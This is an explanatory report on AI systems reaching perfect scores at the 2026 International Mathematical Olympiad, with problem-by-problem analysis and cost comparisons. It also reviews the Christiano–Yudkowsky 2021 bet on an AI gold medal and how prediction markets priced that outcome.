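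## Full marks by both routes at the 2026 Olympiad

AI systems first scored 42 out of 42 at the July 2026 contest in Shanghai. Two language models from China did so under the IMO's own marking, and AxiomProver, a formal prover from the start-up Axiom Math, did so with six proofs in Lean. Several commercially available language models matched them in unofficial tests. Olympiad scores therefore no longer distinguish the best systems from one another.

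The contest was also the largest so far, with 117 teams and 666 students, according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). Seven students got full marks.

### The official marks

The two language models were dots-note-3.0, from the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), and Celia, from Huawei. According to *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an Agence France-Presse report published by GMA News, the companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit their solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention during the test and that the organisers graded the solutions.

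This sounds more orderly than the informal marking at the 2025 closing party that *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* described. But the two perfect scores come from the companies' announcements, not from the official scoreboard that lists the students' scores. The report doesn't give the length of the deadline, so it is unclear whether the models worked within the students' nine hours.

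Neither company's announcement explains how its model works. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that dots-note-3.0 is the lightest of three models in its family and that RedNote promised to release it openly "in the near future". If a company's smallest model can get full marks, its larger ones could probably do so easily. The official markers gave Nvidia's system only 30 points, however.

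### Was the paper hard enough?

The 2025 paper had five fairly easy problems and one very hard one. Without MOHS ratings for the 2026 problems, the students' scores are the best guide to their difficulty. The table gives the median mark for each problem and the number of full solutions among the 12 members of the Chinese and American teams, which finished first and second. These counts come from the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) for China and its equivalent page for the United States. The medians come from *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), an experiment by Cline, which makes an AI coding agent. The last column counts the full solutions by the eight language models Cline tested.

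| Problem | Task | Median mark | Top two teams (of 12) | Cline's models (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combine numbers on a blackboard | 7 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | Prove that two distances are equal | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | Divide a stick in a game | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | Cut up a paper triangle in a game | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| 5 | Find the functions that obey two inequalities | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| 6 | Show that a sequence has a repeating pattern | 0 | 9 | 2 |

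A system that could solve only the problems the typical student solved would have scored 14. The other four problems fill much of the gap that made the 2025 results hard to interpret. The gold threshold fell from 35 to 29.

But the 2026 paper probably had nothing as hard as the 2025 tiling problem, which only six students fully solved. In 2026, the top two teams alone produced nine full solutions to Problem 6 and six to Problem 3. Two of the seven students with perfect scores were on other teams, so at least 11 students solved Problem 6 and at least eight solved Problem 3. Problem 3 may have been fairly close to the tiling problem in difficulty. The full marks of 2026 therefore show that models can handle a hard Olympiad paper, but the same models might not have solved the tiling problem.

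### Sharing a stick

In Problem 3, Liu Bang and Xiang Yu share a stick of length 1. Liu marks up to n points on it, and then Xiang marks up to n more. They cut the stick at every mark and take turns choosing a piece, with Liu going first. How much can Liu be sure of getting?

Evan Chen shows in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026) that the answer is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). Liu should cut the stick in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 and so on. For n = 2 and a stick seven units long, Liu's pieces measure 1, 2 and 4. Xiang can copy the two shorter lengths onto the longest piece, cutting it into 1, 2 and 1. The pieces are now 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The players take one piece each from the equal pairs and Liu gets the remaining 1, so Liu ends with 4 units and Xiang with 3.

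Xiang can do something similar whatever Liu does:

1. Liu's n + 1 pieces form 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible groups, counting the empty one. The total length of each group lies between 0 and 1.
2. Two of these groups must therefore differ in length by at most 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). Leave out any piece that belongs to both.
3. Lay the two groups side by side and copy the cuts in each onto the other. Halve the remaining pieces. Apart from a leftover no longer than the difference between the groups, every piece now has an equal partner.
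4. The partners cancel out, so Liu leads by at most the length of the leftover.

The other half of the proof must show that Xiang cannot do better. Chen proves that Liu's lead is always at least the smallest difference in total length between two separate groups of Liu's original pieces. When each piece is twice as long as the last, that difference is the length of the shortest piece.

Many people tried a simpler plan, in which Xiang repeatedly takes the two longest pieces and either halves one or trims it to match the other. Chen gives an example of a stick in five pieces on which all 32 versions of the plan fail. A prose proof based on this plan might look convincing, and the verifiers of 2025 often missed this kind of mistake.

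### An easy problem for machines

Problem 5 asks for every function f, from positive numbers to positive numbers, that obeys this rule for all x and y:

> √((x² + f(y)²)/2) ≥ (f(x) + y)/2 ≥ √(x·f(y))

The first step is to choose x = f(t) and y = t. Both outer expressions then equal f(t), so the middle one must too. Therefore t, f(t) and f(f(t)) are evenly spaced. Most of the remaining work is showing that the spacing is the same for every t, which leaves the functions f(x) = x + c.

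The typical student got 2 points on this problem, but seven of Cline's eight models solved it. The same models did much worse on Problem 2, a geometry problem. Chen's solution to it adds several new points and shows that seven points lie on one circle. The difference is probably because models have seen many problems that can be solved with a clever substitution. They also couldn't draw a diagram, because Cline gave them only a tool for submitting a solution.

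Chen's notes also contain a small error: they give the answer as f(x) = x + c with c > 0, but c = 0 works as well, since f(x) = x satisfies both inequalities. A model that marked proofs against that answer could take points off a correct solution. Lean would reject any proof that the functions with c > 0 are the only ones.

### Six proofs in Lean

Lean checked AxiomProver's six proofs. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) says that researchers give the system a problem in ordinary prose. The system translates the problem into Lean and develops a proof, which a separate checker then reviews. The earlier provers relied on people for the translation, which was one of the main objections to comparing such systems with students. AxiomProver removes that objection, though someone still has to check the six theorem statements against the original problems.

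The company's published timings come from the December 2025 Putnam contest. Axiom (2026) says its staff received the problems from an official proctor as each session began, and the prover solved all 12, eight of them within the exam time. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* describes the system as a "multi-agent ensemble", in which several AI agents work on the proofs, and lists the time and tokens used for each solution. The first three problems took 110, 185 and 165 minutes and used between 6 and 8 million tokens each. The third proof is 1,333 lines long and contains 78 theorems.

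Those three times total more than seven and a half hours, but the Putnam lasts only six, so the prover must have worked on several problems at once. IMO students get an average of an hour and a half per problem. AxiomProver took longer than that on each of the three, but AlphaProof had needed days.

The sequence in Problem 6 of the 2026 paper shows how far a formal prover has to go beyond calculation. Start with any whole number greater than 1. Each new term is the smallest larger number that shares a factor with every earlier term. From 15, the sequence goes

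> 15, 18, 20, 24, 30, 36, 40, 42, 45, 48, 50, 54, …

and every eighth term is exactly 30 higher. The reason is easy to see in this case. To share a factor with 15, 18 and 20, a number must be divisible by at least two of the primes 2, 3 and 5, and any two such numbers have one of those primes in common. Contestants had to prove that some such pattern appears for every starting number. A computer can list millions of terms, but that proves nothing about the starting numbers it hasn't tried.

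### Twenty-four proofs by one model

The fullest account of a perfect score comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, eight days after the exam. Anthropic gave the model each problem without tools or a scaffold and asked for a rigorous, self-contained proof. The model could produce at most 256,000 tokens per attempt. It solved each problem four times independently.

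A model wrote a marking rubric for each problem, and Anthropic's staff checked it against published solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, then judged every proof separately. A proof counted as correct only if all three accepted it, and they accepted all 24.

A panel of models is weak evidence by itself, since earlier ones had passed many wrong proofs and two of these three judges came from the contestant's own maker. Anthropic therefore had human experts mark one proof per problem, the first in each packet, and all six got 7 out of 7. Anthropic had fixed this choice in advance, so it could not pick the best of the four. As a small exception to the procedure, Anthropic repeated any attempt that ran out of tokens with the model set to think less. One of the 24 solutions needed this.

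The repeated attempts give better evidence of reliability than a single perfect paper can. If the model had the same chance of success on every attempt and all 24 verdicts were right, its success rate was probably above 88%, because at that rate it would get 24 out of 24 only about one time in twenty. But even a system with an 88% success rate would get full marks on a six-problem paper almost half the time, so the systems with one perfect paper each could have been considerably less reliable than their scores suggest.

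Opus 5 also needed far less computation than the open systems. Even if all six of its solutions had reached the token limit, they would have totaled about 1.5 million tokens, while Nvidia's six submitted proofs took about 707 million and earned 12 fewer points. Opus 5's token limit per attempt was almost eight times Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking limit in Huang and Yang's scaffold, and it drafted and checked its solutions on its own.

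### From seventeen dollars to twelve cents

Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four AI models, according to GMA News: one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Axiom Math, and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Das wrote on LinkedIn that all four got full marks. GMA News does not say who marked the answers, so these scores are weaker evidence than the official ones or Anthropic's.

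Cline ran eight language models, including Kimi K3, with its own software and published what they cost. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 marked the proofs without being told which model had written each one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements.

| Model | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | $0.12 |
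| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 16 | $0.23 |

Cline notes that other groups had reproduced GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score. Kimi K3, however, scored seven points lower than in Das's test. The difference may come from the markers, the software or luck. The costs in the table are lower than what Cline spent, because it ran each model several times, kept the model's best score on each problem, and counted only the price of the best run.

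Its headline result needs the same caution. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which anyone can download, scored 30 points for 12 cents, which would be enough for gold. But it solved only Problems 1, 4 and 5. The other nine points are partial credit from automatic markers, which had several attempts to choose from. If official markers took off two points, as they did with Nvidia's system, DeepSeek V4 Flash would have 28 points and a silver medal.

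Even so, the exam still has some use. Cline's eight models scored from 16 to 42 points, so researchers can still use it to compare small or cheap models, and to compare the large ones on price and speed. They can also measure how often the large models fail, if someone pays to run and mark the same problems many times.

### Research problems as tests

Companies now test their best models on mathematics closer to research, and some of these tests check only final answers. One is ArXivMath, which MathArena compiles each month from new research papers. Anthropic reports that on the 49 problems of June 2026, Opus 5 scored 90.8% without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol 86.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 66.0%. A new set every month reduces the risk that a model has seen the problems, but a model still gets credit for a right answer with a bad argument. RiemannBench, a private set of 25 problems by professors, graduate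 students and former IMO medalists with doctorates, also checks only answers.

First Proof is a closer successor to the Olympiad, because expert mathematicians mark whole proofs. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports on the June 2026 round, which had ten research problems. The organisers required publicly available models, and only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to the terms. GPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the problems. A scaffold from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University solved six or seven by letting GPT-5.5 Pro call other companies' models when it got stuck.

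The scores are ranges because research has no equivalent of the IMO's marking scheme. The judges accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, which is roughly a journal's standard for "accept with minor revisions", and some proofs were borderline. The organisers paid the experts to mark together at Harvard for two days. Some attempts cost almost $1,000 and still produced a wrong answer. The proofs also lacked many citations, which an Olympiad marker would never notice.

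One successful proof took an approach that the people who posed the problem had considered but found too tedious. Burnham had doubted that AlphaProof's long case analysis would be much use outside contests. In research, where there is no four-and-a-half-hour limit, such tedious work can evidently settle a question that people had put aside.

For formal proofs, Lean hosts lean-eval, a public leaderboard of hard problems, most of which have a known solution in prose. The comparator tool verifies every submission automatically, so no human has to mark them. However, the test only works for mathematics that can be stated in Lean without much preparation.

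OpenAI went straight to open problems, releasing ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science on questions where the main result had seen no progress for at least a decade (Willison, 2026). An internal version of its next model, Astra, found the solutions for less than $2,000 each by OpenAI's estimate, and the company published Lean versions alongside them. Willison points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

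## The bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky

By the summer of 2026, the best models could get full marks at the Olympiad for a few dollars. In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued online about whether a machine would win gold by the end of 2025, and both thought it probably wouldn't. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who took part in the 2008 Olympiad, put the chance at 8%. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that AI may destroy humanity, put it at 16% or more. They staked credibility rather than money, on terms Christiano set out in a February 2022 post called *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

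### Gradual or sudden

The bet came out of a larger dispute about how AI would transform the world. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander summarizes both positions. World output now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano expects output to double over a complete four-year period before it ever doubles within a single year. He reasons that a slightly worse version of any useful machine usually comes first and is useful too. People would therefore see the transformation coming and have some time to prepare.

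Yudkowsky thinks some inventions, such as the nuclear bomb, have no useful weaker version. His other main example is evolution. The step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees roughly quadrupled the number of neurons and changed little, while a similar step from chimpanzees to humans led to mathematics and spaceships. Even if weaker AI could do valuable work, he expects regulators to keep much of it out of the economy until it is too late to serve as a warning.

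These views are hard to test against each other because both predict steady progress for years. The two men looked for events they clearly disagreed about and found very few. Yudkowsky named some that seemed more likely under Christiano's view than his own, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year or someone spending $10 trillion to train one model, but Christiano didn't expect those either. They also looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a surprising prediction, but found nothing that would be settled in time.

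The Olympiad came up because Yudkowsky said he would not be at all surprised by a run of shocking theorem-proving results in 2023 and a gold medal in 2024. Christiano would have been very surprised, but he warned in the post that the question mostly tested one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so they had no disagreement about methods to settle, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Christiano's gradualism is also mainly a claim about crowded and economically important fields. Theorem proving was neither, so a sudden jump there would not contradict it.

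### From 4% to 8%

Christiano's first estimates were lower, at about a 1% chance of a gold in 2024 and less than 4% by the end of 2025. He then went through the ten IMO papers from 2011 to 2020 and imagined how a very impressive automated prover would do on each. Four looked out of reach, and four looked tough but possible. He could picture a machine winning gold on the other two, from 2011 and 2015.

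Christiano raised his forecast for gold from 4% to 8% because he had forgotten how often solving four of the six problems is enough. In such a year, an AI could win gold without solving the two hardest problems, and it would have four contests in which to get lucky. He kept the 4% forecast for a harder event, an AI solving the hardest problem on a paper.

Yudkowsky put less work into his number. Someone told him that forecasters on the site Metaculus gave an AI about an 8% chance of winning the IMO Grand Challenge by 2025, and he doubled it. He then noticed that the challenge required the AI to be open-source before the contest, called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle", and restated his forecast as the chance that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

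Other readers thought both numbers were low. One commenter gave 30%, guessing that the problem would prove easier than most people thought. Another thought most people working in deep learning would give more than 16%. This made Christiano uneasy about the bet, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to be the one with the unusual opinion.

### What a win was worth

Christiano measured credit in bits. Under this kind of scoring, a forecaster loses −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability he gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who was certain and right loses nothing, and one who said 50% loses one bit whatever happens.

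| Forecast of a gold by 2025 | Bits lost if yes | Bits lost if no |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 8% | 3.64 | 0.12 |
| Yudkowsky, 16% | 2.64 | 0.25 |
| Commenter, 30% | 1.74 | 0.51 |
| Coin toss, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The credit one person gains over another is the difference between their losses. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or exactly 1 bit, over Christiano. If it didn't, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bit, over Yudkowsky.

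A bit is easier to picture as a bet with points. Each man gets 100 points and splits them between yes and no according to his forecast. Christiano puts 8 on yes and 92 on no, and Yudkowsky puts 16 on yes and 84 on no. They then divide all 200 points in proportion to what each put on the correct answer. If the answer is yes, Yudkowsky ends up with about 133 points and Christiano with about 67, so someone who had trusted them equally would then give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. If it is no, Christiano ends up with about 105 and Yudkowsky with about 95.

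The payoffs are unequal because both men thought AI was much more likely to miss gold than win it. They are fair, but they also mean that neither man could expect the bet to provide much evidence for his view. Christiano would gain 0.04 bit on average if his 8% was right, and Yudkowsky would gain 0.05 bit on average if his 16% was right. Christiano would have needed to win seven or eight such bets in a row to gain the one bit that Yudkowsky could get from a single gold medal.

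Christiano wanted Yudkowsky to give a higher probability if he believed it, and offered him more credit for doing so. With a forecast of 32%, Yudkowsky would have gained 2 bits if an AI won gold, but lost 0.44 bits instead of 0.13 if none did. Yudkowsky had said "at least" 16%, but after emailing him, Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

Calling the result a win for Yudkowsky is therefore a little misleading. He gave 84% to the outcome that didn't happen, and he lost more bits than he would have with a 50% forecast. The commenter who forecast 30% beat him by 0.9 bit, nearly the same margin by which he beat Christiano.

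### The hardest problem

To avoid arguments about which problem was hardest, Christiano wrote a rule. Problem 6 counts as the hardest unless it is geometry, or it is algebra and Problem 3 is combinatorics. In either case, Problem 3 counts instead. He would rather have chosen after seeing each exam, but thought it better to commit to a procedure.

In 2024, Problem 6 was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule picks Problem 3. AlphaProof solved Problem 6 but not Problem 3. Without the exception, people would have had to argue about whether a solution that may have taken days counted. The exception seems reasonable for that year, since Evan Chen also rated Problem 3 harder.

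Problem 6 in 2025 was a combinatorics problem about tiling a grid, so it was the problem that counted under the rule, and no system solved it. The event to which Christiano had given a 4% chance therefore didn't happen by the deadline, although several systems solved every problem on the 2026 paper.

Readers had criticized this part of the forecast from opposite directions. One pointed out that a problem can be very hard for students and trivial for a machine. For example, take the inequality a² + b² + c² ≥ ab + bc + ca. The left side minus the right side equals

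> ½[(a − b)² + (b − c)² + (c − a)²]

and a sum of squares is never negative. A program can search for such a formula mechanically, and the reader thought that Problem 3 of 2005 might have a one-line computer proof of this kind. That reader considered solving the "hardest" problem likelier than winning gold.

Christiano accepted much of this. He guessed that there was about a 10% chance of a three-variable inequality appearing in the hardest spot at one of the four contests, and that a serious attempt would then have a 50% chance of solving it. That scenario alone gives about 5%, so his 4% looks low by his own estimates, unless he doubted that anyone would make a serious attempt.

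The other critic, who had served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest harder than the IMO, thought that gold should be much more likely than solving the hardest problem. A geometry program could supply up to 14 points. If a machine could also solve an easy combinatorics problem and had a specialized solver for certain equations, it could reach 35 points in a year like 2015 while still being far from able to solve Problem 6. AI did reach gold without solving Problem 6 in 2025, though it did so with language models rather than a set of specialized solvers.

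### Why silver did not count

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had missed gold by one point in 2024, but their silver did not count in Yudkowsky's favor. Christiano had said in advance that he considered lower medals much more likely than gold, perhaps 20% for "bronze or silver", and that winning one would not change his mind. He invited Yudkowsky to make separate predictions about lower medals if he wanted credit for them.

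The gap between 20% and 8% reflects which problems he thought a machine could solve. He listed them before the 2025 contest in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold. They were Problems 1 and 4, geometry, inequalities in three variables, functional equations and equations in whole numbers. He thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard, one-of-a-kind combinatorics problems. The 2024 result fitted this view well, since the two systems failed only on the combinatorics problems.

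He estimated that a machine with these abilities would win gold in 10–20% of years. He thought the danger to his forecast was that a fairly traditional theorem prover would score 28 points in a year when 28 was enough for gold. The 2024 result came close to this, falling one point short of gold, but the systems had also run far longer than the terms allowed.

### Settling the terms before July 2025

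The two forecasts differed slightly. Christiano's was about an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky's was about a capability existing by the end of the year, which could include a model that appeared in the autumn and had not been trained on the problems. Austin, who created the Manifold question, said it would resolve yes if either man confirmed a success.

This left traders to guess what the two men would accept. In early 2025, some of them argued over whether a new model's gold-level score on the 2024 problems would count if OpenAI could confirm that the model hadn't seen them. Christiano answered that he would now judge only by the 2025 contest, and that he expected Yudkowsky to agree. When a trader asked Yudkowsky whether he would rule on unclear cases, he replied that the debate had been noticeable enough that he and Christiano would work out how it had settled, and hopefully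 write it up.

Christiano's long comment then dealt with most of the likely disputes:

- The AI could write formal proofs in any system, or prose proofs to the standard expected of contestants. In prose, it could draft many proofs but had to submit one.
- Only complete solutions counted, as in the Grand Challenge. If a company marked its own proofs, he would accept the marks as long as they looked defensible.
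- People could translate the problems into a formal language, but the translation could not make a problem easier for a human contestant or give away the answer.
- The system had 4.5 hours for each day's three problems.
- Before the contest, the software and the computer cluster had to exist, and someone had to have chosen the version to enter. A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best one.

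Christiano also planned for incomplete reports of the time taken. If a system solved Problem 4 almost instantly, solved one other problem that day and failed on the third, the company might not say how long the system spent on the unsolved problem. Christiano would then assume that the remaining 4.5 hours were divided equally, with 2.25 hours for each of the other two problems. The second solution would count if it reportedly took two hours, but not if it took three.

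He also said he would have given the looser version, in which a company could attempt the 2025 exam until the end of that year, a 10% chance instead of 8%. He wouldn't have been happy to lose that way, but he conceded that Yudkowsky could reasonably claim victory.

Based on published information, the time limit would have excluded both formal provers that eventually solved five problems in 2025. The language models from OpenAI and Google fit the rules much better. Their scores did not depend on partial credit, and Christiano allowed any automatic method of choosing among internal drafts. He had also promised to give the benefit of the doubt to attempts made within a week of the contest.

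Neither man insisted on the Grand Challenge's requirements of Lean proofs and a public model. According to comments under the original post, Christiano confirmed the success, and the Manifold question then resolved yes.

### The promised updates

In 2022, Christiano wrote down how losing the bet would change his views. His probability of transformative AI by 2040, AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, might rise from 25% to about 40%. His probability of a hard takeoff, the sudden kind that Yudkowsky expects, might rise from 30% to 50%. He would also take a loss as a sign that the future is harder to predict than he had thought.

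These are large changes for one exam, but they are consistent with the rest of his forecast. Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, and the other change multiplies the odds by about 2.3. If a gold had a probability of 8% and would raise the first figure to 40%, then the much more likely outcome, no gold, should lower that figure only slightly, to about 23.7%, so that the weighted average stays at 25%.

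But the post also promised a "somewhat more limited" update if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. Christiano had not put numbers on the smaller update, so the increases to 40% and 50% are upper limits on what he had committed to. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* also called the result not very clear cut, because Christiano had mostly doubted that a machine could solve the hardest problem. It added that many people had by then gone far beyond the first forecast, giving a 40% chance to transformative AI by dates such as 2029.

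Christiano had already assessed his forecast in the comment he wrote before the contest. He thought he had made the classic mistake of overestimating how hard his own specialty was, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the prediction of Christiano's he most disagreed with. He didn't consider his first, very low numbers a failure to foresee AI progress, because he had corrected them within a week just by looking at old papers. He suspected that the same bias, and a wish to be consistent, had still lowered his final number. He said the larger cause was that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

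Christiano gave this outcome a probability of 8%, which means it should happen if progress is somewhere above the 92nd percentile of his expectations. By his own account, then, the world was already close to the point where he would lose the bet.

### What one bit can show

There is a decent case for taking the result seriously. Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on few tests, and they had given different forecasts for this one in advance. Yudkowsky worried in 2021 that Christiano might excuse a surprise by saying that theorem proving had been underfunded and that larger models had filled the gap. Christiano ruled out that excuse at the time. He answered that even with far more spending and all the easy improvements, he didn't expect a machine to get that far so soon, but one did.

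The bet was arguably a poor test of their views on AI progress, partly because of how they chose their probabilities. Christiano wrote that it compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while the interesting comparison was between their models of the world. Yudkowsky had doubled someone else's forecast to get 16%, and his argument about chimpanzees and nuclear bombs gives no reason to choose that number over 12% or 30%. A person could also expect an early gold while believing in gradual progress, as many deep learning researchers probably did.

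One reader objected to the original advice that people should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight if the bet resolved yes, and suggested a factor of 1.05 instead, which is 0.07 bits rather than 1. Christiano largely agreed, moved the advice to a footnote, and added that it would be reasonable not to update much. Scott Alexander reacted similarly to the bet in 2022: if it happens, "update a little towards Eliezer, I guess".

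The 2025 results also fit both views. Progress between March and July was abrupt when measured by exam scores but, as Epoch AI argued, much smoother when measured by the difficulty of the problems solved. In the original debate, Yudkowsky had said that smooth trends might underlie sudden changes in what AI can do, but that this would be little comfort if nobody knew where on the trend the changes would come. Christiano had replied that he was happy to make gradualist predictions about any benchmark people named. His prediction for the Olympiad was too low, but he could still be right about most benchmarks.

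I think the reader who proposed 1.05 was too strict about the forecasts but about right on the worldviews. Under the scoring rule, one bit is a fair score for who did better on this question. The result is worth only a small fraction of a bit as evidence on whether AI will transform the economy over years or over days.

A bet on economic growth would test the disagreement more directly. In the comments on his 2022 post, Christiano proposed betting on whether the economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. But he acknowledged that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

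## Prediction markets and expert surveys on an IMO gold

Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on forecasts of 8% and 16% in their bet, while traders on prediction markets kept revising theirs until the result came in. A "yes" share pays a fixed amount if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 45% of the payout implies a probability of about 45%. In the first half of 2025, traders became steadily less confident that AI would reach gold that July, although two companies were about to do it. Their gold didn't count on some markets that seemed to be about the same event.

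### From 82% to 45%

Traders on the Manifold question about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, used a play currency called mana. The question's page shows price changes next to some comments. There is a 20-point rise next to a comment about a retracted article saying that DeepMind had reached silver level, and a 30-point rise next to one that was posted with Google DeepMind's official announcement in July 2024 and begins "It's over". The two rises may overlap.

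Reasoning models gave traders a second reason to buy. When OpenAI presented o1 in September 2024, one trader concluded that a company might need only a model that could spend longer on hard problems, not one specially trained in mathematics. A 7-point rise appears next to a comment in which someone asked who was testing o3-mini, a later reasoning model, on the 2024 exam.

The price then fell for months. The table compares it with the price of a stricter Manifold question, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, which covered only the 2025 contest. Except in the first row, the prices are from the date shown or earlier.

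| 2025 | Question about the bet | Stricter question |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | 82% | 77% |
| 25 May | 69% | 52% |
| 7 June | 58% | 45% |
| 9–12 July | 45% | 38% |

Manifold traders' doubts were mostly about when AI would win gold. In late May, they put a 92% chance on a gold by 2027, according to the related questions listed under *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO*.

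The odds may have fallen further in the last week. After the announcement, one trader recalled that the odds had dropped from 50% to about 26% in a week because nobody had heard of a company trying. The trader didn't name the market, but 50% is closer to the bet's price than to the stricter question's. Another trader remembered buying "yes" on the bet at about 20% but didn't say when.

Under the bet's scoring rule, a forecaster who gave 82% early in the year and kept that forecast lost about 0.3 bits, while one who followed the market price down to 45% lost about 1.2 bits.

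### Why traders sold

The most popular evidence for "no" was the March test in which most released models scored under 5% on the USA Olympiad. A trader, pietrokc, posted it on both questions and thought it should greatly change AI enthusiasts' views. Others in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* replied that the question was not limited to language models. Even pietrokc agreed that language models had never been the most likely route to gold.

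This was a reasonable reply, because many of the people buying "yes" were thinking of AlphaProof. But the sellers also had arguments against AlphaProof. It had failed at combinatorics in 2024, had perhaps been lucky that Problem 6 was a functional equation, and had needed days. The last point held up, since ByteDance's formal prover still needed days in 2025.

The sellers had good evidence against both the released language models and the formal provers, but the gold came from language models that nobody outside the companies could test. There were some public signs of progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25% on the same USA Olympiad in early April, although pietrokc pointed out that the problems had already been public for two weeks. In May, Google reported 49% for Deep Think. The probability on the stricter question still fell from 52% in late May to 38% in July.

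Some traders relied on much weaker evidence. One person bought 500 mana of "no" after hearing Terence Tao on a podcast and guessing from a remark that he might have inside information. Another worried that the organisers would choose problems AI found hard. A third replied that the jury selects problems only to test the students.

### Thirty percent or seventy

In the spring of 2025, a trader on Manifold asked why the real-money markets were at 30% when Manifold was at 70%. Someone guessed that the real-money markets required an open-source AI.

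This was essentially right. Polymarket's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* had about $1 million in trading volume and 929 traders. According to the start of its rules, the market resolves "yes" if "any AI gets a gold medal". But the rules name the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as the resolution source, and the market resolves "yes" if either one shows that an AI has won "the challenge/prize". Both projects required entrants to share their systems publicly. Kalshi's real-money market listed the same two projects.

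A price on such a market combines two probabilities:

> P(yes) = P(an AI reaches gold) × P(the result counts, given that it does)

If the real-money traders had agreed with Manifold's 70% for the first probability, a price of 30% would imply about 43% for the second (0.30/0.70 ≈ 0.43). This estimate is rough because the two sites had different traders and only one site used real money. Even so, a trader could be confident of a gold and still think 30% was a fair price.

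After July 2025 the first probability was close to 1, and the price depended almost entirely on the second. In the last recorded trades, a "yes" share that would have paid a dollar cost 0.1 cents, so the market evidently resolved to "no". DeepSeekMath-V2, which anyone could download, solved five of the 2025 problems before the market's deadline, but that wasn't enough for a "yes" because the traders were betting on an award, and neither project had given one.

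Polymarket still treated an IMO gold as a future event in September 2025, when it opened *Nothing ever happens AI edition*, a bet that none of five AI events would occur by the end of the year. One of the five was "AI wins IMO gold medal", although OpenAI and Google had announced their golds two months earlier and the next contest was ten months away.

The 2026 version shows the effect of the rules even more clearly. In June 2026, before the contest, "yes" traded at 82 cents on Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*. In August, after several systems had scored full marks, it traded at only 15 to 22 cents on *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, a later Polymarket copy of the same market. The systems' ability was no longer in question, so the fall must come from doubts about what would count. But only about $10,000 had changed hands, and a few people can move the price that far in such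 a small market.

The two Manifold questions differed in smaller ways. The stricter one required a report by 20 August 2025, while the question about the bet ran until the end of the year and needed only one of the two men to acknowledge a success. Solutions would be online the day after the exam, and pietrokc expected that by December models would have trained on them and some company would claim a gold anyway. This possibility probably explains part of the 17-point gap in late May. The gap had narrowed to 7 points by July, perhaps partly because Christiano had posted detailed terms that ruled out an AI built after the contest.

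### Does a public model count?

Other forecasts were specifically about a public system, and their probabilities were low from the start. In early July 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 17% chance that someone would win the AIMO Prize's main award that year (*In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize*, 2023).

The gold results didn't settle these questions, but Huang and Yang's five solutions nearly caused a dispute because they had used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was public before the contest. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) still resolved "no" on 29 July. Its creator relied on MathArena's tests, in which no released model came near gold, and objected that Huang and Yang had given the model hints, since anyone who knows the solutions can nudge a model towards them.

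One trader asked for more time, since other people might still find better ways to prompt the old models. The creator refused, but promised that if someone found a strategy that took one of those models to gold on the 2025 problems, and the same strategy then took it to gold or close to it in 2026, everyone who had bet on "yes" would get twice what they would have won.

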